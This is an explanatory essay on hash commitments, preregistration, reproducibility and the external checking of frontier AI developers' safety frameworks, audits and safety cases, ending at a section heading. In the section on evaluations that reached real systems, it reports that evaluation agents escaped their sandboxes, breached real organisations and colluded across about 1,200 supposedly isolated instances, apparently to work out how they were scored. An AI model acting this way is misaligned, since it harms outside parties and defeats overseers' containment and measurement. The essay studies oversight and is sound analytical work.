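A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing.

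A *commitment* uses these properties to fix a file without showing it. The team publishes the hash now and the file later, and anyone can then hash the file and check that the two hashes match. The team can't substitute a different file, because it would need one with the same hash.

The file doesn't stay secret if it is easy to guess. If the team commits to the sentence "The monitor will flag 43 of the 50 planted breaches", a colleague can hash all 51 versions, from 0 to 50, and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a long random string, to the file before hashing and keeping the salt secret until it reveals the file. The colleague would then have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible if it contains 128 random bits.

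### Fixing a test before running it

A committed test of the monitor could go like this:

1. The team writes down the claim, the test, the inputs, the code and the pass rule, for instance that the monitor must flag at least 40 of 50 planted breaches and at most three of 100 clean logs. It also says what will happen if a run crashes.
2. It hashes every file, adding a salt to anything that must stay secret, such as the planted breaches. It then lists the hashes in one file and hashes that file, so that a single hash covers everything.
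3. An outside service records the hash and the time it arrived.
4. The team runs the test.
5. It releases every run, including failures and crashes, with the files and salts.
6. Somebody outside the team checks the hashes and recomputes the result.

Some AI researchers now work roughly this way. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicting knowledge in language models, is one example. The researchers recorded and hashed the system, the competing methods, the data, the scoring program and the hypotheses before producing any output on a test. They then ran each test once. They amended the third protocol less than a day after freezing it, because other data had revealed a flaw in their measurements. The amendment has its own hash and date, and they kept the original measures alongside the new ones.

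They report that at that point they had seen only the third test's progress, not its answers or scores. A reader can check what the amendment changed, but has to take their word for what they had seen.

Software can enforce the freeze. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run long experiments, the program would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes. But the researchers had left the preregistration documents out of this check. They recorded the hashes of those documents afterwards, from the version they had uploaded before the run.

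*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used a similar lock and an append-only log of deviations. The researchers tried to complete one part of the experiment five times. Before the fifth attempt, they committed to reporting that part as missing if that attempt failed too. It failed, and they left the gap in the results instead of estimating a value.

### What a git history can prove

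Many programmers would do all this with git, a system for recording versions of files. Each *commit* contains a snapshot of the files, a date and the hash of the previous commit. The commit's own hash covers all of this, so changing a file in an old commit changes the hash of that commit and every later one.

A commit's date is unreliable because it comes from the committer's computer, where a simple setting can change it to any other date. The committer can also replace the whole history with a new chain of commits that has different files, convincing dates and consistent hashes. Only someone who kept a copy of the old chain, or at least one of its hashes, can tell that it has changed. A history that has never left the team's computers therefore can't show an outsider what came first. Once other people hold copies, rewriting it unnoticed becomes much harder.

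In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the rules for one series of tests have a commit time of 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026. The run began 18 seconds later, and its log includes the commit it used. This links the result to an exact version of the rules, so an accidental edit to them would be detectable. The record wouldn't persuade someone who suspected that the experimenters wrote the rules after running the test, because they controlled the clock, the commit and the log. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) accurately calls such a commit an "internal pre-registration boundary".

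In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), each protocol file has its own hash in its header, and a program recomputes the hash at every commit. This catches accidental edits, but someone who changed both the file and the header would pass the check. The researchers can't make that change undetected, because an outsider holds a copy of the original hash.

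The remedy takes the coding team little work. A commit's hash covers the whole history before it, so the team can send that one hash to an outside service and get an outside date for everything up to that commit. The protocol of *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) has two parts, and OSF, a public registry for research plans, dated them 1 and 5 October 2026. The experiment's code recorded each registration's address before sending the first question. By the same reasoning, settling whether Hadley preregistered his benchmark would take an outside record of when the file first appeared, not just a date in CANONIC's own git history.

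Even a date recorded by an outside party proves only that a file existed by then. The team could run the test in secret on Monday, write a pass rule to suit the result, register the rule on Tuesday and repeat the test in public on Wednesday. To prevent this, the test can depend on something nobody knew on Tuesday. For example, the protocol could use the next national lottery draw to select 50 test logs from a collection of 5,000.

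### One pass in ten tries

Suppose an ineffective framework passes a strict test 5% of the time and an effective one passes 80% of the time. If the team commits to one test, runs it once and the framework passes, the likelihood ratio is 16, and the manager's confidence that the framework is effective rises from 50% to 94%.

If the team instead runs ten independent tests and reports only that it passed one, the chance that an ineffective framework would get at least one pass is

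*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%*

An effective framework would almost certainly get at least one pass in ten too, so the ratio falls to about 2.5 and her confidence rises only to 71%. If the team showed her all ten results, one pass and nine failures, she should conclude that the framework almost certainly isn't effective, because an effective framework would get exactly one pass about four times in a million, and an ineffective one about 32% of the time.

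The 40% figure holds only if the tests are independent. For ten runs on the same cases with small changes, it would be lower, though usually still above 5%.

Committing to one test in advance prevents this kind of selection, but only if the team can't commit to many and reveal one. The team could register 51 predictions, one for each number of planted breaches that the monitor might flag, with a different salt for each so that nobody can tell they are related. After the run, it could reveal only the correct prediction, which would have a genuine hash and date but would not be evidence of foresight.

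The manager therefore needs a full register that lists every planned test before it starts and gives its result, or the reason there is none, by a set date. Under a proposal for auditing AI research agents, *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), every audit that someone starts also uses up part of a preset error budget, even if nobody finishes it. For example, a team that wants ten attempts and a total error rate of 5% could make each test strict enough that an ineffective framework would pass only 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one false pass in the ten attempts would then be 4.9%.

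Without a register of all trials, unpublished negative results can go unnoticed. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites figures showing that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, but only 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about two thirds of published trials would be positive. Researchers can calculate the 48% only because they have a list of trials that includes the unpublished ones.

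### Whether fixing plans in advance changes results

Psychologists have tried preregistration on a large scale. In a *Registered Report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) trace a prototype of this format to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The 96% is implausibly high as a record of all the research psychologists did, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect would come out positive only 90% of the time.

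The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the format. An earlier version, *Positive result rates in psychology*, acknowledges that the study was observational, that the two groups of papers were sampled differently, and that the gap might be somewhat smaller without replications of earlier work. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they are less sure of. Poor quality in the Registered Reports is a less likely explanation for the gap. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports much higher than similar ordinary papers for rigour and about the same for novelty.

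The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116, and more of them included an advance calculation of how many people were needed.

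This may be partly because ordinary preregistration, unlike a Registered Report, lets researchers and journals drop a disappointing study. The counting method may also hide a difference. For the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted results that matched a planned hypothesis, but for the others they counted nearly every test in the results section. Minor tests are probably positive less often, which would lower the rate for the studies that weren't preregistered. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

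A registration also does little unless somebody compares it with the published paper. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that new social psychology findings replicated very well when researchers used preregistration and other careful practices. Because the project's original plans were on record, Bak-Coleman and Devezer could show in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability hadn't been its original outcome and that the analyses behind the claim weren't preregistered, although the 2023 paper said they were. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Its notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), also mentions outcomes and analyses chosen "with knowledge of the data".

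The coding team could imitate a Registered Report by asking the company's security department to review its plan and publish the result, whatever it is. This protects against a failed test going unreported, which a hash alone does not do.

### What each kind of rerun rules out

After the team releases its files, an outsider can repeat the work in several ways, listed here in order of how much each changes the original test.

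| Rerun | Error it makes unlikely if the result holds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the result from saved outputs | Someone miscounted or altered the reported figures | The saved logs are false or incomplete |
| Regenerate the outputs | Someone invented the logs, or they came from one lucky run | The monitor's code contains a mistake |
| Rebuild the checker from its specification | The original monitor misapplied the written rules | The rules suit only these tasks |
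| Use new inputs | The result depended on the original tasks | The rules suit only this agent and code base |
| Use a new system | The result depended on the home system | The measure of success is wrong on both systems |

Recomputing and regenerating are forms of *reproduction*, which means getting the same result from the same materials. Testing the same claim with new inputs or on a new system is *replication*. Rebuilding the checker falls between the two because it runs a new program on the same data.

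A rerun further down the table doesn't check everything that the ones above it check. If an outsider writes a new monitor and runs it on the team's 300 saved logs, agreement between the two monitors suggests that the first applied the rules correctly, but not that the logs are accurate. Similarly, the framework could succeed on another company's code base even if the original report contains a counting error.

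Regenerated outputs rarely match the originals exactly, because an AI agent can act differently each time. If the agent breaks a rule in an average of one task in 300, a month of 300 tasks has a 37% chance of no violations and an 18% chance of two. A rerun with two violations therefore hardly contradicts an original run with none. The team and the outsider should agree before the rerun on how large a difference counts as a failure.

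Rebuilding a checker requires a complete specification, which published papers often lack. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that only 45.4% were fully specified. They propose publishing research as structured packages that include code, raw outputs and failed attempts. In their tests, these packages raised AI agents' success at reproducing results from 57.4% to 64.4%, so missing details were only part of the difficulty.

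SCORE, a large project on the social and behavioural sciences, attempted both reproduction and replication. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers whose analyses the researchers repeated, 74% gave at least approximately the same result. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the success rate was higher for journals that require data sharing.

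*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers with new evidence, and about half of the papers held up. The figure ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success. The two studies covered different papers, so the difference between 74% and about half is only a rough guide to how much harder replication is.

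### Language-model results that nobody could fully reproduce

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) started with 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences, all with experiments on language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. They could get only five of the 18 to run. They partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

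The researchers ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until the cost reached 500 dollars. They checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. In one study, GPT-4 had correctly translated programs from Python into other languages 79.9% of the time. In 15 reruns, the range was 45.6% to 55.3%. In another study, a method for improving prompts had helped models summarise code in three languages, but in the reruns it made the summaries worse in two of them.

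A match was also sometimes weak evidence. In one of the partly reproducible studies, a measure of precision varied from 50% to 82% between runs of the same experiment, so many different published figures would have fallen within that range.

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to AI. Six of the 18 studies had missing files and six had unclear software versions, with some overlap. Official badges for reusable materials didn't help much either. Half of the papers with one didn't meet its requirements a year later.

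The failures don't show that the original figures were wrong. For most of the five papers, neither the paper nor its code stated an exact model version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also deliberately didn't ask the original researchers for help. They measured how far an outsider could get with the published materials, for papers from two conferences that used one company's models.

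Hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, are hard to rerun exactly. The provider can retire a model, as happened in five of the 18 studies. A general name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different versions over time. Researchers can't hash the model's weights because they don't have them, and even a fixed version can give different answers to the same question. OpenAI says fixed versions remain stable, but Angermeir and colleagues couldn't test this because so few papers had used one.

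The coding team can reduce the problem by recording the exact model version and saving every response, so that others can still recompute the result after the provider has retired the model. If the team runs the model on its own computers, it can also commit to a hash of the weights, though identical weights don't guarantee identical outputs on different hardware.

### Two frozen protocols

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports a test that others can recompute. Zhu and Chang evaluated a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision system by dividing the system into 24 components and planting faults in them under three levels of demand. After choosing thresholds on development data, they froze the protocol and ran 1,440 new cases with different random seeds. The published package includes the simulator, the saved data and a verifier. The verifier recalculates the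 results without relying on the reported summaries, and all 56 of its checks passed.

They also decided in advance when the method should give no verdict, and reported those cases. Only 55 of the 72 combinations of component and demand level had enough clean data to serve as a reference. None of the 20 components in the main safety test gave a stable false signal. With so few components, the true rate of such signals could still be as high as 13.9%, which is below the protocol's limit of 20%.

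The verifier comes from the same project, so its 56 checks are mainly evidence against calculation errors. The paper names no outside service that dated the protocol, and the study uses only one simulator. Outsiders can still regenerate the data with the paper's package, a run that took about three hours on the authors' computer.

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) includes two frozen protocols for Praxa, a system that controls what AI agents may do and checks whether their actions happened. Both protocols have the status HOLD, with no confirmatory trials recorded. One would test Praxa in 420 groups of attack and fault scenarios. The other would compare two versions of an agent on 89 programming and computer tasks, with each version attempting each task five times, for a total of 890 trials.

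Creadore writes that publishing these protocols does "not constitute preregistration". Before the first trial of each stage, someone independent would have to sign and timestamp a list of the exact materials, including the version under test, which the team hadn't chosen yet. This rule is sensible because the team could otherwise try several versions and enter the best one.

A comparison elsewhere in the paper shows why the record of attempts matters. Each of the two designs succeeded in all 180 of its trials, and the new one used 37% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. Creadore discloses that this was the fifth run, that it followed changes made in response to earlier runs, and that two early runs left no public archive. He therefore treats the comparison as development evidence. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have assumed it was a first attempt.

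Praxa also has hashes for evidence that outsiders can't inspect. The software passed all 1,027 unit tests, but nobody outside the project can currently recompute that count, because the raw reports are missing from the repository and much of the code is private. If the reports were released, a hash would reveal whether they had been changed since it was recorded.

### Mistakes that a perfect record preserves

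Committing to a protocol in advance doesn't make a weak test stronger. If ineffective frameworks nearly always pass, a pass means little whether or not the team hashed the protocol. The commitment only stops the team from weakening the test further after seeing the result. Creadore writes of Praxa that hashes identify files but don't certify that a test is well designed.

Hashed data can also be false. If the program that logs the coding agent's actions drops every command that ends in an error, the logs will omit some attempted violations. Even if the team honestly hashes those logs within seconds, outsiders can use the hash to confirm only that nobody has changed them since. Detecting the omission requires a second source, such as the operating system's record of commands. CANONIC had the same limitation, since its claims could cite a dated record and still be false.

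Zhu and Chang give an example of accurate data that can lead to a wrong conclusion. Their paper includes a detector that raises an alarm when demand no longer resembles the data it was set up with. On data with no planted faults, it raised 29 alarms in 45 trials. Anyone can recompute that figure, and it looks like a false alarm rate of 64%. But demand had changed in 30 of those trials, and all 29 alarms came from those 30. The detector worked as intended, and calling its alarms false would wrongly assume that demand stays the same whenever no fault is planted.

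Reruns don't reveal an error shared by everyone who performs them. If the 12 rules omit a danger, an outsider who recomputes the coding team's result, regenerates the logs or writes a new monitor will miss it too. Testing on new tasks or at a second company won't expose the gap either, unless someone counts the damage as well as broken rules.

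## How AI developers' own safety frameworks are checked

Much like the coding team, the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether their models pass. A wrong decision by a frontier developer could do far more damage, though, because these frameworks cover dangers such as large cyberattacks and models helping people make weapons.

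Most of the frameworks follow the same sequence:

1. The developer defines a threshold, a capability that would make a model much more dangerous.
2. Staff evaluate new models to see whether they have that capability.
3. If a model has it, or might, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer or tighter security for its weights, and tests them.
4. Senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

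An error at the second step can leave the later steps untested. If the evaluators don't prompt the model skilfully enough to bring out a capability it has, the model is recorded as below the threshold and nobody has to ask whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Who evaluates and who decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

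OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release and gives some outsiders access to its models. *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outsiders sometimes review OpenAI's methods instead of testing the model themselves, as they did for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. This can catch a badly chosen test, which rerunning the test would not, but it won't show whether OpenAI reported the results accurately. OpenAI (2026) issued a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

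Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

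Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), since April the trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

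The terms of such a review are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they may publish their criticisms. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so in the terms used for the coding team, it tests conformance but not effectiveness.

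Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves much to the company's judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, a doubled year would bring a gain of about 81 times. Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

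In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold. It also said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

After the policy's first year, Anthropic also disclosed that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Such an admission is more credible than a clean report. But Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

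AI developers can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Because the rules can change, evidence that Anthropic kept to them in 2025 is only weak evidence that it would meet the same rules now.

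Google DeepMind sets *critical capability levels* for misuse, for automated machine-learning research and for models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It also uses lower alert thresholds, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next scheduled test are below the critical level too. This assumption is safe only if DeepMind has correctly estimated how fast capabilities can grow between tests.

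### An index rated by Anthropic's own models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude leads. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

A model may give too much credit to work by a similar model, but a constant bias of this kind can't explain much of the rise. Suppose the rater wrongly credits Claude with a fixed share of the tasks that people led. In February people led nearly all of them, and the index was below 1%, so the fixed share can't have been much more than 1%. With the same bias, an index of 26% in August would mean that Claude led about 25% of the work.

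But the bias may not have been constant. A rater that wrongly counts doing most of a task as leading it would make few mistakes when Claude does little of each task, and many more once Claude does a lot. Replacing the rater with a newer model could also have changed the result. The result depends, too, on the definition of "leads", which Anthropic chose.

The index is therefore fair evidence that Claude's role grew considerably, but weak evidence that the share in August was 26% rather than, say, 15%. Outsiders could estimate the share to within about six percentage points by rating 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the models' ratings. This would take fairly little work, but Anthropic would have to let them read its internal research records.

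### What twelve frameworks promise

Nobody can check whether a developer kept its promises unless the promises are definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored the commitments of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it all, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

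| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The bottom row of the table shows the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best commitment any of the 12 developers had made on each criterion. That score is three times the median, so the low scores can't be due only to the benchmark being strict.

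Almost no developer described a way to find kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Many of the important commitments in these frameworks use phrases such as "may consider". A developer that says it may consider pausing keeps its word whether it pauses or not, so an outsider who learns that it followed its framework still can't tell whether it paused when it should have. California's SB-53 may have accidentally made this worse. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

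The scores are based on what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores would be too low for a developer with good undocumented practices and too high for one that ignores its commitments. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model and its tests). Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

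SaferAI wasn't fully independent either. Its researchers had proposed the risk management framework that the criteria come from, and it had helped G42, which ranked third, write its safety framework. The paper discloses the work for G42. Readers can use the published quotations and reasons to rescore any criterion, which protects against bias better than a claim of neutrality. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

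### Six outsiders read a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and Barrett and colleagues reviewed it as an exercise in how outsiders can review safety cases. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The team had links to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's in London, and SaferAI.

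The reviewers worked almost entirely from published material and had no access to any internal hazard analysis or description of the system. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on their draft.

Each team member first read the safety case alone, to avoid being influenced by the others' opinions. The team then went through the argument step by step, looking for *defeaters* (reasons why a step might fail), and wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who build a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

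Some of the gaps they found concern what the case was about:

- DeepMind didn't make clear whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- It didn't define "severe harm" in the case. The reviewers had to supply a definition, such as losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident.
- It didn't specify whether the assured system included tools and long-term memory or only the language model.
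- "Internal deployment" could have meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- Nothing in the case specified when it would stop being valid, although DeepMind was working to improve some of the capabilities whose absence it relied on.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent erroneous orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither company's staff intended any damage, and ordinary oversight didn't prevent it.

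The reviewers judged that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model had performed on those tests, but only weak support to the broader claims about what it could do in use. Two reviewers reached this view by thinking in terms of likelihood ratios. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence but published no figures, because these would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Anyone who tried to put a single ratio on a long safety argument would face the same difficulty.

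Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if DeepMind meant it as research. DeepMind may also have internal documents that would fill some of the gaps. Failing to define severe harm is a fault either way, since nobody can check a claim about it without knowing what counts as severe. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing enough detail to criticise, and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

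### Four levels of audit

An AI company can call almost any outside look at its work an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still has to assume |
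|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, using the model through its programming interface, with some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, decision records and staff in several departments | The parts examined are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
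| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Nobody has an evasion technique that the designers of the checks don't know |

At the first level, the auditor relies mainly on the company's statements. At the second, AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence by repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations and checking that the model under test is the one customers use. This can reveal careless work or the selection of favourable results.

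At AAL-3, the auditor can examine every training run, deployment and decision as it happens, instead of only a sample, and the audited company can't pay for the audit. An AAL-4 audit must be reliable even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

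The value of a clean audit depends on which failure the reader is worried about. Suppose a three-week AAL-1 audit has a 60% chance of detecting careless safety work, a 5% chance of detecting deliberate concealment, and never reports a problem that doesn't exist. A reader who initially gives each problem a 50% chance should, after a clean audit, be 71% confident that the company isn't careless but only 51% confident that it isn't hiding anything.

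Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the leading ones move up to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, so the paper's claims about demand for audits deserve some caution. Its list of what each level fails to detect is more credible because it works against that interest.

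By these standards, the review of DeepMind's safety case falls below AAL-1, because the reviewers neither tested the model nor saw internal documents. They still found important faults in the argument, and the review took about four months of one person's work.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

To find out whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, a developer has to let it try. Evaluators do this in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that should have no route to real targets, but several sandboxes failed in 2026.

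In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the first one about three months or more after it happened.

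eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. The company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

METR published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

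These findings cast doubt on the test's results as well as on its containment. Agents that share information form one cluster, though evaluators usually treat their runs as separate evidence. By the design-effect formula that veterinary researchers use for herds, 1,200 runs in a single cluster with a correlation of only 0.1 provide about as much evidence as ten independent runs. If the agents were also working on the scoring instead of the task, their scores may not measure the skill the evaluators meant to test.

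The incidents also happened during tests, whereas the frameworks are best at controlling the decision to release a model, which comes too late to prevent harm during a test. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, safeguards during development become compulsory only when a model reaches the Critical threshold, so the evaluators' judgement about whether it has done so also affects how carefully they have to run the tests.

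### What rules and pledges require

The most detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model for each serious risk before it goes on the market. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

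The code requires that evaluators have enough access, information and time, and treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days, which makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result.

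The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it must justify the decision to the EU's AI Office and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. If something has gone wrong in a tenth of an evaluation's outputs, five random samples have only a 41% chance of including an affected output.

Signatories also have to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months. The code distinguishes between whether the company followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks, which developers can easily confuse.

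Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can quickly become outdated. Anthropic, for example, revised its safety policy four times between late February and early July 2026. An auditor would need to examine each version in force during the year and check which models the company released under it.

Other commitments are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see a problem while there is still time to fix it. They could also come to share the developers' assumptions, and the engineering standard IEEE 1012 treats embedded checkers as much less independent than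 a separate organisation. The evaluators' value will depend on who pays them, whether they choose what to examine and whether they can publish without permission.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The promise of an auditor is hard to value without an assurance level, because a three-week audit is a very different check from one with access to a company's records for three years.

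### The developers' case for checking themselves

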